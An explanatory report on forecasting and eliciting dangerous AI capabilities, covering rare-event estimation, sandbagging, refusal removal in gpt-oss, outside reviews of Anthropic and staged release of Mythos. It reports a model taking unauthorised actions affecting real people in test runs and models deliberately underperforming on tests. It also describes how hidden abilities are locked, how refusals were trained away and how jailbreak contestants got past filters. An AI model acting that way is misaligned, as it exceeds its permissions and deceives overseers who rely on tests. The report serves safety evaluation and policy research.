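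Jones and colleagues tested the method with queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, forecasting risks for up to about 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all test sizes, 72 per cent were that close, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. If both figures cover the same forecasts, those that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average.

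Most of these experiments measured the chance of one exact sentence, which takes little computation but leaves out other wordings of the same instructions. In a smaller experiment that counted any answer containing a telltale keyword, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or about 1.5-fold.

The method also assumes that users will send the same mix of queries as the testers did. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, explain that if the test misses a rare and risky kind of query, the forecast describes only the common kinds and comes out too low. Using real prompts marked as toxic, they forecast the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one of the worse examples, a test of 250 prompts underestimated the highest risk among 2,050 other prompts by a factor of about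 60. Retraining the model made such forecasts more accurate, but Schwarzer and Niekum tested this only on kinds of prompt that the training had included.

Other researchers have reduced the computation needed to estimate each query's probability. Angell and colleagues altered a copy of the model so that it misbehaved more often, then corrected for the change. If the altered copy is 1,000 times as likely to write a particular harmful answer, each instance of that answer counts as a thousandth of an occurrence. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than querying the original model repeatedly. For probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks the rare event into a series of likelier steps and multiplies their probabilities. For example, six steps with a one-in-ten chance each give a probability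 of one in a million.

OpenAI has tried to forecast misbehaviour using real conversations instead of invented tests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took about 1.3 million conversations with OpenAI's models, had a newer model rewrite the last reply in each, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. Overall, the forecasts for that model were no more accurate than assuming it would misbehave as often as its predecessor, although they did better for behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

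OpenAI does not expect this method to measure anything rarer than one message in 200,000. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would have about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of a million. The old conversations also don't include tricks that people will invent only after they have the new model. The method is therefore better at predicting how a model will behave with ordinary users than what a determined adversary will get from it.

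### Why a large public is not a large testing team

The formulas are based on the number of tries, but users often repeat what has already been tried. A million people who paste the same popular prompt into a model test little more than one person who pastes it repeatedly. An adversary who learns from each refusal, however, may achieve more in 50 tries than the formulas predict for thousands.

The number of people trying also matters less when a task needs skill. If only an expert could recognise that a model had designed useful laboratory equipment, a million novices would add almost nothing to the rate of discovery. Getting round safeguards can take skill too. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of harmful request in every system it tested. But finding jailbreaks for biological misuse took experts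 40 times as long for one model as for another released six months earlier. In the starting case above, if the adversaries' rate of discovery fell 40-fold, their average search would lengthen from two weeks to 80 weeks.

Most users aren't searching for hidden abilities. The programmer Eric Raymond wrote of open-source software that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", meaning that somebody will spot any mistake if enough people can read the code. Coding Horror's *Given Enough Money, All Bugs Are Shallow* calls the Heartbleed flaw, which affected about 18 per cent of secure websites, a turning point for this idea. Millions of people depended on the code and anyone could read it, but very few did, and the flaw went unreported for about two years.

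Some organisations offer bug bounties, which are rewards to outsiders for finding bugs. *Decentralized Attack Search and the Design of Bug Bounty Schemes* shows mathematically that even an unlimited crowd may fail to find a bug, unless some people can search without spending effort or money, or get something out of the search itself. Inviting more people can even lower the chance of success, presumably because each person expects someone else to get the reward first and so makes less effort. The AI Dungeon players who found step-by-step reasoning in GPT-3 needed no reward because they were already playing for fun.

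### What harmless users contribute

Harmless users may find a capability before adversaries do, even if few of them are looking, because there are so many of them. Suppose harmless users would together make the discovery at an average rate of two times a week, and adversaries at a rate of 0.5 times a week. A harmless user would then be first 80 per cent of the time, and the first discovery would come about three days after release on average.

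The developer benefits only if it hears about the discovery, and someone who thinks a trick is just amusing may never report it. If one in ten harmless discoverers reports the capability, reports arrive at a rate of 0.2 a week, and the developer gets one before adversaries find the capability in only 29 per cent of cases.

Harmless users may also post what they find, which informs the developer and adversaries at the same time. Anyone can copy a prompt in seconds, so an adversary no longer needs to be good at searching, and the first person to misuse the trick may only have copied it. The developer may still prevent misuse if it can change a safeguard quickly, but a private report would have given it more time.

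### When AI agents do the searching

AI agents let one person make as many tries as a crowd. In the race above, suppose agents make both sides ten times as fast. The testers' chance of finding the capability in their eight weeks rises from 55 to 99.97 per cent. If they do miss it, the adversaries need only 1.4 days on average to find it, instead of two weeks. So equally good agents help the side that has the model to itself before release, but leave it much less time to deal with anything it missed. If only the adversaries have agents, the testers' chance stays at 55 per cent and the adversaries still need only 1.4 days on average.

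The gain is smaller when many capabilities are hard to find. In the example with equal numbers of easy and hard capabilities, making the testers ten times as fast raises the share they find from 54 to 78 per cent. They still miss 45 per cent of the hard ones.

Agents built on the same model may also share blind spots, so 1,000 copies could make the same mistake 1,000 times. Giving each copy a different file to search, as Carlini and colleagues did, at least avoids duplicated work. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) tries to avoid wasted effort by using the results of a quick first round to choose which prompts to try more times.

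Developers also have to choose between a few good agents and many cheap ones. Jones and colleagues compared two Claude models as automated testers, one costing 10 to 100 times as much per query as the other. They forecast which model would find the more dangerous query on the same budget, and were right 63 per cent of the time. Always choosing the model that won more often would have been right 54 per cent of the time. When the difference between the models was large, the forecasts were right 79 per cent of the time. In one example, the weaker model won because it could make ten times as many tries.

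Adversaries may let a model use more tokens (short pieces of text) on a task than testers do. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would complete 80 per cent of hacking tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. It limited the model to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it could compare results over time, and warned that this understates what leading models can do. A developer that tests its model with a low token limit may therefore underestimate how quickly an adversary with a higher one would find a capability.

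## How can developers find dangerous capabilities before release?

A developer has sole access to a new model for weeks or months before release, but this helps only if its tests draw out what the model can do. If they don't, the developer may release the model believing that it can't write malware, and a user may show within days that it can.

Part of this elicitation gap exists at release, because some users already know better methods than the ones the testers tried. The rest appears later, as people invent new methods and build tools. A developer can narrow the first part by testing more thoroughly, but can only allow for the second by treating a model as dangerous somewhat before tests show that it is.

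### Why an ordinary test understates ability

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can break into a company's network, makes one request, and records a failure because the answer is poor. The model may be incapable of the task, but the poor answer could have other causes.

A model may fail a test of something it can do because the request was badly worded. GPT-3, for example, scored poorly on multiplication partly because OpenAI's test left it no room to write out its steps. The tester may also have been unlucky, since a model that succeeds once in ten tries will usually fail on the first. Or the model may have lacked a tool. Without a terminal to run commands and read the results, it can't check whether an attack it writes works.

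A model that refuses to answer can appear unable to answer. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) tested gpt-oss before OpenAI released it with open weights. One test asked for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The planned release version scored zero because it refused to answer. After the researchers trained it to stop refusing and gave it extra training in biology, it did better than human experts, who scored about 20 per cent.

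Testers can also miss capabilities when they or the model have too little time. In *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a benchmark of realistic cybersecurity tasks, models succeeded considerably more often with 60 minutes than with 30, and slightly more often still with 90. Testers can run out of time too, especially if they work outside the company and get access shortly before release.

Finally, a model may perform below its ability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which some models gave worse answers to people who introduced themselves as uneducated. When a model conceals its ability during a test, researchers call it *sandbagging*. This can happen without any scheming by the model, for example if a developer tries to remove dangerous knowledge but only hides it, or if somebody deliberately trains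 the model to fail safety tests.

### How large the gap can be

The gap is hard to measure because five extra points on a mathematics test and five on a programming test may represent very different improvements. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) converted both into the same unit, the *compute-equivalent gain*, which is how many times as much computing power a developer would have needed for training to get the same improvement without the new technique. If a model trained with an amount *C* performs as well with the technique as a model trained with *C′* does without it, the gain is *C′*/*C*.

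For example, one team taught a fairly small model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. The model then beat GPT-3 on several kinds of question, though GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing power to train. On those questions, learning to use tools helped at least as much as training with about 20 times the computing power would have.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of the original training | Running cost |
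|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 times as high |
| Using a calculator, a search engine and similar tools | More than 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Using a web browser | More than 13 on one set of questions | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Writing 100 answers and letting a second model choose | More than 26 on one mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times as high |
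| Dividing the work among copies of the model | More than 10 on one programming test | None | About 80 times as high |

These techniques were cheap. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power to train GPT-4 cost about $50 million. A technique that needs 0.1 per cent of that would cost $50,000. A criminal gang could afford this, although it would also need someone with the skill to apply the technique.

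The figures are rough because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and could often calculate only a minimum from other people's results. Most of the gains also apply to only one kind of task, so a gain of 20 in arithmetic does not make a model 20 times better at anything else. The models are also old, and developers now build some of these techniques into a model before release, so users have less to gain by adding them.

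Newer models benefit more from being allowed to work for longer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at Britain's AISI, 2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far more tokens than usual. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the researchers allowed 5 million tokens per attempt, about 78 times the roughly 64,000 in a typical published test. When a model's notes became too long for it to read at once, it replaced the older ones with a summary. It could also submit up to 999 answers, and in half the runs it was told whether each one was right.

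Scores kept rising well beyond the usual token limits on that exam and on tests of research mathematics, work in a computer terminal, and hacking. The hacking tests allowed up to 100 million tokens per task. Newer models generally scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks. A developer that compares a new model with its predecessor under the same low limit may therefore miss much of the improvement.

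Telling a model whether its answer is right makes a test easier, and how realistic this feedback is depends on the crime. A hacker's model can find out whether an exploit works by trying it. Someone following a model's instructions for growing a dangerous microbe might wait weeks to learn whether they worked and, if they failed, might not know which step had gone wrong.

Raising the spending limit has a similar effect. In *CyberGym-E2E*, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 11.0 per cent of tasks with a $5 limit and 19.2 per cent with a $10 limit. More than half of its runs ended early because they reached the limit, so even the higher figure is probably too low. Letting models retry failed tasks with feedback on the first attempt added another five to seven percentage points.

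A larger budget doesn't always help. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), success on an attack benchmark rose with the budget, but on a defensive benchmark the best model used about a tenth as many tokens as some weaker ones. Test results can also mislead. DeepSeek v4 Pro seemed to gain almost nothing from a larger budget on the attack tasks, but the testers had stopped its runs too early to learn what it would do with more.

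A score is hard to interpret without knowing how the testers obtained it. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic research on AI, reports that in tests by the nonprofit METR, the elicitation method mattered much more on some tasks than which version of a model was tested.

### Recovering an ability that somebody has hidden

In an ordinary test, nobody knows the model's true ability, so testers can't tell how much of it they have missed. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding a known ability in a model and then trying to recover it.

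Researchers trained "password-locked" models, which answered as well as they could when a question included a password and otherwise imitated a much weaker model. In one experiment, a capable programming model copied the bad code of a model with about a seventh as many parameters. The researchers locked abilities in programming, mathematics, finding mistakes in code and answering multiple-choice questions. Then they tried to unlock these abilities without the password, mostly by training the models further.

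For tasks that needed a long answer, showing the model a single good answer was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because the model learns so little from a one-letter answer. Training on one kind of problem also unlocked the model's ability on other kinds, including some that the researchers had locked with a different password.

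Bad examples worked less well, however many there were. If the examples came from a weaker model, the locked model ended up better than the weaker one but below its own hidden level. When the researchers could recognise a good answer but not write one, they could often recover most of the ability by rewarding the model's better attempts. This depends on the model producing some good attempts. It could therefore fail for an ability that no human has, since nobody could supply good examples and the model might never show the ability by chance.

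Greenblatt and colleagues knew which models they had locked. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) made the problem harder by having one team hide models' abilities from another. The hiding team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose. It gave some of the models odd habits, such as using double negatives, to confuse the testers.

In the first round, the testers had 160 person-hours. They could read the models' answers, try different prompts and look for signs of deception in the models' internal activity, but they could not train the models. They classified one of the five models correctly, mistaking all three honest models for sandbaggers and missing one of the two real sandbaggers. In the second round, they had another 80 person-hours and could train the models, and they classified two correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would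 give two or fewer correct answers half the time, so five models are too few to measure the testers' accuracy precisely. But the results give no reason to trust prompting and inspection against someone who is trying to defeat them.

Training still recovered the hidden ability. A single correct example from the test was enough to restore the full performance of every sandbagging model, but training on other tasks or training the models not to refuse did not. Greenblatt and colleagues, by contrast, found that unlocking one ability often unlocked others. The hiding team in the later study was trying to prevent this, so a developer would be wise to train on the specific task it is worried about.

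The testers had trouble because training sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose. The cause of the improvement matters less to a developer deciding whether to release a model. If training on one example makes a model much better at writing malware, the developer needs to know that, whether or not the model was sandbagging.

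Both studies are limited because the researchers hid the abilities themselves, using a method that training may undo unusually easily. Training might be less effective at recovering abilities that a model hid for its own reasons, although the model's written reasoning might reveal that it was hiding them.

### A stronger test, step by step

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss show how a developer can do this. The company would be unable to monitor users or withdraw the model after releasing its weights in August 2025, so Wallace and colleagues first tried to build the most dangerous version that an adversary could realistically make.

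The researchers began by deciding which adversary to imitate. Someone with an ordinary account can only write prompts and connect tools, but someone with a copy of the weights can retrain the model. They assumed a skilled team that could retrain the model and spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. For a model that stays on the developer's own servers, that would be the right adversary to imitate only if users could pay to retrain it or thieves could steal the weights.

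The next step is to match that adversary's tools and budget. In its tests of gpt-oss, OpenAI used the same training software as for its leading models and gave the model a web browser and a terminal. Many developers promise something similar. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' published safety policies, gives one company 75 per cent on this point. The company promised to match its testing effort to the resources of likely attackers but did not state what it thought those resources were.

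Next, testers remove the model's refusals. Wallace and colleagues did this by rewarding the model for complying with harmful requests until it refused almost none, and its general scientific ability did not decline. They used this version as the starting point for all their other work, because anyone who can do the same training can remove an open-weight model's safeguards.

The most expensive step is to train the model on the dangerous task. For biology, the researchers combined existing question sets with new material. For example, they had another model insert mistakes into laboratory instructions and trained gpt-oss to find them. For hacking, they used capture-the-flag exercises and reserved the hardest ones for the final test. They also blocked websites that contained the solutions.

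| | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training | Expert questions and faulty laboratory instructions | 264 practice exercises |
| Effect | Large gains on many tests, partly because the model stopped refusing | Slight gains, within the margin of error |
| Compared with OpenAI's o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's four tests, worse on the others | Equal or worse on every test |
| Main weakness | Finding mistakes in laboratory instructions | Managing time and persisting with a good approach |

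On four more biology tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit, the retrained model did about as well as o3 on average. It also scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1, a leading open-weight model of the time. On OpenAI's simulated company networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded at all without hints.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss failed at hacking mostly because it was bad at long tasks in general, so training it to hack could not help much. A later model that manages its time well on long tasks might gain far more from the same training.

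A developer should also measure how results change as effort grows. Asking the model many times and taking the most common answer made no difference in biology, but repeated attempts did help in hacking. The model would need an estimated 367 tries at each professional hacking exercise to reach a 75 per cent success rate. An attacker could make that many tries while searching for flaws in a private copy of a program, but hundreds of failures on a company's live network would probably raise an alarm.

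The last step is to add a margin for progress after release, which Davidson and colleagues call a safety buffer. Suppose a developer estimates that its model would become dangerous if it had been trained with 30 times as much computing power. A new technique that improved the model as much as a 20-fold increase in training compute would leave it below that threshold. Two techniques equivalent to 5-fold and 8-fold increases would take it over the threshold if their effects multiplied, since 5 × 8 is 40. Davidson and colleagues found it unclear how much people could gain by combining techniques, so a careful developer would assume that the effects multiply, at least for an open-weight model, which can't be recalled.

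OpenAI decided to release gpt-oss. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal safety group concluded that even the retrained version of gpt-oss did not reach "High" capability in biology or hacking. OpenAI defines "High" capability in biology as the ability to give novices meaningful help in making known biological threats. On most biology tests, another open-weight model already scored as well as gpt-oss or nearly as well.

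The tests had biases in both directions. OpenAI did not retrain the rival open-weight models, so it probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what adversaries already had. But its training material contained no real zero-days, and it used simple software to connect the model to its tools, so an adversary with better material might have got further.

Comparing each release with previous ones can also let risk accumulate, as Wallace and colleagues point out. If every new open-weight model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, each release will look acceptable, but after ten of them the public may have a model that nobody would have approved in one step. A developer therefore needs a fixed limit on risk as well as a comparison.

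### Checks by outsiders

A developer that tests its own model has a financial reason to find nothing alarming, and its staff may share the same blind spots. Outside testers can help with both problems if they get enough time and access.

Government institutes do some of this work. For example, Anthropic gave AISI two versions of Claude Mythos Preview. McFadyen and colleagues report that the newer one was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. Outsiders who test only an early version may therefore reach a reassuring conclusion that is out of date by release.

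Easy tasks, too little time and dependence on the developer for information can also limit an outside test, as METR's work with Anthropic shows. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved, so the tasks were too easy to set an upper limit on its ability. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but wanted more time and information to be confident. For the next version, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Anthropic could also edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

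METR has reviewed Anthropic's reasoning as well as its models. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covers a February 2026 report in which Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low. The reviewers did not think Anthropic had adequately supported this conclusion. Anthropic's models had reached the top of the scale on most of the relevant tests, so its judgement rested on a survey of 16 of its staff.

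A second review, from October, dealt with the danger that a model might cause a catastrophe by pursuing its own aims. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had argued that this risk was low, partly because its models were unlikely to be very good at acting undetected, though it acknowledged that they might be better at this than it believed. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

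This fairly light review used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but removed nothing. Although the review is not about adversarial users, it shows how much can depend on elicitation. If people think a model is safe mainly because its abilities are limited, they lose that reason once somebody finds that the tests understated those abilities.

Five days earlier, Anthropic had announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access similar to that of its own employees. It said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. The first results appeared on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but says they might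 already have crossed one of Anthropic's early-warning thresholds. A companion piece, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

METR now sees more, but readers still have to take much of it on trust. Cotra (2026) objects to this in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that the field has no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. Unlike an accountant checking a company's books, an AI auditor has few agreed rules to apply, so other researchers need to see the evidence to work those rules out.

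Companies also pay members of the public to find problems. In February 2025 Anthropic challenged people to get past a new set of filters and make Claude answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Within a week four of the 339 participants had succeeded on all eight, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. Contests like this mostly test safeguards, and getting past a filter doesn't necessarily show whether the answers would work in a laboratory.

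AI companies usually forbid users to bypass safeguards, so researchers who do so without permission, even in the public interest, may lose their accounts or receive legal threats. In March 2024, hundreds of researchers signed an open letter asking the companies for a "safe harbour", a promise not to punish people who test models in good faith and report what they find.

People who find dangerous capabilities also need somewhere to report them. The usual process for disclosing software flaws works less well for AI models. The same jailbreak often works on several companies' models, so telling one company leaves the others exposed. There may also be no complete fix, in which case publishing the jailbreak could help adversaries for a long time. A shared channel that sends each report to every affected developer would solve the first problem but not the second.

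### What the law requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring the procedure above. Signatories that develop the most capable models agree to elicit capabilities as well as realistic misusers could, to guard against sandbagging and, with some exceptions, to bring in independent testers. The code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires developers of these models to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave.

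American state laws rely more on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also summarise the results and describe what part outsiders played. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. A developer could comply with a disclosure rule by accurately describing a weak test, but it would then have to defend that test in public.

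### Cost, danger and proof

Strong elicitation is expensive because a developer imitating an adversary with millions of dollars has to spend a comparable amount, and it may need to consider several adversaries and several kinds of danger. But the techniques that Davidson and colleagues studied typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. A developer can also start with cheap tests and continue only where the results come near its limit for dangerous capabilities. If it can't afford to match a wealthy state's spending, it can test at several smaller budgets, extrapolate from the results and leave a wider safety margin.

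A more troubling objection is that testing may create the danger it is meant to find. OpenAI trained a version of gpt-oss to help with biological threats, and a thief could have stolen it. OpenAI kept those weights private and published only a general description of its methods. Even a model without special training can do harm when testers turn off its safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of AISI's 43 test runs.

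AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, as it did for all such tests at the time, but it no longer does so routinely. Isolating the model makes a test safer, but it also removes a tool that real attackers have, so the test may understate what they could do. Testers can partly make up for this by giving the model saved web pages and realistic imitations of the services it would attack. Skipping a dangerous test doesn't remove the danger if the developer then releases the weights, because an adversary can carry out the same training without isolation.

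No test can prove that a model lacks an ability. A better prompt may always exist, and a rare behaviour may not appear in any number of tries that a developer can run. But a developer can still estimate how good its testers are by hiding known abilities in copies of the model, as Greenblatt and colleagues did, and counting how many the testers recover. If they recovered all of 20, the developer could be 95 per cent confident that they would miss no more than about 14 per cent of similar abilities. Natural abilities may be harder to find than planted ones, so the real miss rate could be higher.

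Tests also become less reassuring as models improve. When a model fails a hard task despite months of effort by a well-equipped team, the developer has some reason to think that criminals will fail too. But if the tests are too easy to set an upper limit on the model's ability, as METR's were for Mythos 5, the developer can no longer use them to argue that the model lacks the ability, and has to rely on safeguards and on controlling who can use the model.

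## Does staged release give defenders a usable head start?

A developer that finds a dangerous ability in a new model can release the model in stages, so that defenders can use it before attackers do. The head start is useful only if defenders can fix the flaws the model finds before attackers get a model that is as good. Large companies with early access to Anthropic's Mythos in 2026 used it well, but the volunteers who maintain much of the world's open-source software couldn't keep up with the reports of flaws.

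### What a developer can hold back

In 2019, OpenAI published smaller versions of GPT-2 before the full model. This approach lets a developer watch how people use a weak version before publishing a stronger one. But some abilities appear only in large models, so people may not see them in a small version, and defenders can't use it to find what they could find with the full model.

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to vetted users first. This approach gives defenders the full capability while everyone else waits. But the developer has to decide who counts as a defender, and it is easier to vet Microsoft than one person who maintains a widely used program from home.

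A developer can also release a model to everyone but withhold its dangerous functions. *How to Use Claude Mythos*, a guide on the personal website mythos.one, reports that Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which declines high-risk requests about hacking and the life sciences or passes them to an Opus model, while only vetted organisations can use Mythos 5.1. The public gets most of the model's benefits this way, but an attacker needs only a jailbreak to reach the withheld functions and no longer has to steal anything.

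The developer can also *withhold the weights*, so that people have to use the model through the developer's service. The developer can then close accounts, tighten safeguards or take the model offline. Vetting and withheld functions both depend on keeping the weights private, because neither works against someone who has a copy.

### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters and could continue a news story fairly convincingly for a few paragraphs. OpenAI worried that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, so at first it published only a version with 124 million parameters. It released versions with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion on 5 November. In the meantime, it let a few outside research groups study the larger versions.

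In August, two days after OpenAI's third release, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, published their own full-size model. They estimated that the computing cost about $50,000. The head start had therefore lasted about six months, and for the last eleven weeks before its final release, OpenAI was withholding a model when anyone could already download a similar one.

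In November OpenAI reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its staff had found people on public forums discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but nobody doing it. OpenAI had also built a detector that recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's text, but didn't consider the detector accurate enough to use alone.

The staged release probably doesn't explain the lack of misuse, since no known wave of misuse followed the full release either. More likely, GPT-2 wasn't very useful to criminals, who already had templates that worked. OpenAI also monitored only what people wrote in public. GPT-2 is therefore better evidence about how long a head start lasts than about what defenders can do with one.

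### How long a head start has to be

A head start ends when someone leaks or steals the model, a rival releases an equivalent that attackers can use, or an equivalent open-weight model appears, whichever happens first.

Leaks can happen quickly. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted a link to them on 4chan. Unauthorised access to a model on the developer's own servers does less lasting damage, because the developer can cut it off. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that a few people had been using Mythos Preview without permission through a contractor's systems, though apparently not for hacking.

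Suppose the head start lasts *T* months, and the model finds all the flaws on the first day. If repair times are exponentially distributed with an average of *m* months, meaning that every unfixed flaw has the same chance of being fixed in the next week however long it has waited, the share fixed in time is

1 − e^(−*T*/*m*).

With a six-month head start and an average repair time of four months, defenders fix about 78 per cent of the flaws.

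| Head start | Average repair time | Fixed in time | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 4 months | 95% | 5% |
| 6 months | 4 months | 78% | 22% |
| 3 months | 4 months | 53% | 47% |
| 3 months | 2 months | 78% | 22% |

Only the ratio of head start to repair time matters, so halving the repair time helps as much as doubling the head start. Defenders have some control over how fast they make repairs but very little over when a rival catches up.

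The 78 per cent is optimistic because it assumes the model finds every flaw on the first day. If it instead finds them at a steady rate over the six months, the share still open at the end is (*m*/*T*) × (1 − e^(−*T*/*m*)), or 52 per cent, because defenders have had little time to fix the flaws found last.

Nobody knows in advance when a head start will end. Suppose it ends when the model leaks, a usable rival model appears or an open-weight equivalent is released, and that these would take 24, 8 and 12 months on average. If the chance of each stays the same from week to week, the first of them will happen after four months on average. If repair times follow the same pattern and also average four months, each flaw has only an even chance of being fixed before the head start ends.

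The formula also treats each repair as independent of the others, but one maintainer may have to do them all. In a six-month head start, a project that can fix ten flaws a month will fix 60, which is enough if the model finds 50 flaws but only a tenth of the total if it finds 600. A better model that found even more flaws would only add to the backlog.

People also have to install each fix. Exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, according to a study by the credit-rating company Moody's that Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026. A three-month head start could be over before a typical flaw is patched.

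### How soon other models catch up

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. A year earlier it had estimated a lag of about a year, but it used a different method, so the gap may not have shrunk by that much. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, cites an anonymous source who said some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Many leading open-weight models are Chinese, so the two figures are at least compatible.

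Ninety days is also how long the software industry conventionally waits after discovering a flaw before disclosing the details. If the estimates are right, the head start from a new model is about as long as maintainers normally expect to have for fixing a single flaw.

These estimates cover general ability, and the lag in hacking ability could be longer or shorter. Attackers also may not need an equally capable model. The AI-driven attacks that Britain's NCSC reported in November 2026 exploited old weaknesses, and some used cheap open-weight models. Early access to a better model helps defenders against attacks that require such a model, but it doesn't protect an organisation that hasn't installed last year's fixes.

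OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on a range of hacking tests before any known open-weight model did, and Anthropic itself had released Fable to the public by July. GPT-5.5 and Fable both had safeguards, so whether their release ended defenders' head start over attackers depends on how well those safeguards worked.

### What Mythos's first users did with it

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks. About 50 organisations had access to Claude Mythos in the first weeks. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, and wrote that abilities like the model's would soon spread.

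Anthropic reported that by 22 May the partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their software. Several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Palo Alto's latest release contained over five times as many patches as usual.

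The developer reported these figures about its own product, and its partners had some reason to speak well of a model they were getting early. But outsiders can easily check a patch in Firefox, and Mozilla had little to gain from falsely reporting 271 embarrassing mistakes in its own code.

Early access to a model doesn't let a company fix everything it depends on. Palo Alto had been a partner for about six months when attackers broke into its firewalls in October through flaws in PHP and Linux, which the company uses but didn't write.

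Anthropic widened access in steps. It invited about 150 more organisations in June, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. It also ran a separate Cyber Verification Program, which let security professionals use its models without some of the usual safeguards. In October it merged the two schemes into three levels of access, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

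OpenAI has a similar scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. It began in February 2026 and lets individuals prove their identity and companies apply for whole teams. In April OpenAI offered some of these users GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse fewer security requests. Identity checks can reach far more small teams than a list of chosen partners, but they don't establish what someone intends. To compare the two schemes, outsiders would need to know how many flaws each scheme's members fixed and how many members misused their access, neither of which the models' test scores measure.

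### The backlog in open-source software

Glasswing has worked much less well for software that nobody is paid to fix. Anthropic itself used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By May it had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75, or 14 per cent.

Anthropic reported that serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, but that average can only include flaws already patched, so it leaves out the slower ones that were still unpatched. If repair times had followed the exponential pattern with a two-week average, 14 per cent of the flaws would have been patched about two days after the reports went out. Anthropic said that it was probably missing some patches, because maintainers don't always announce them, and that several maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly.

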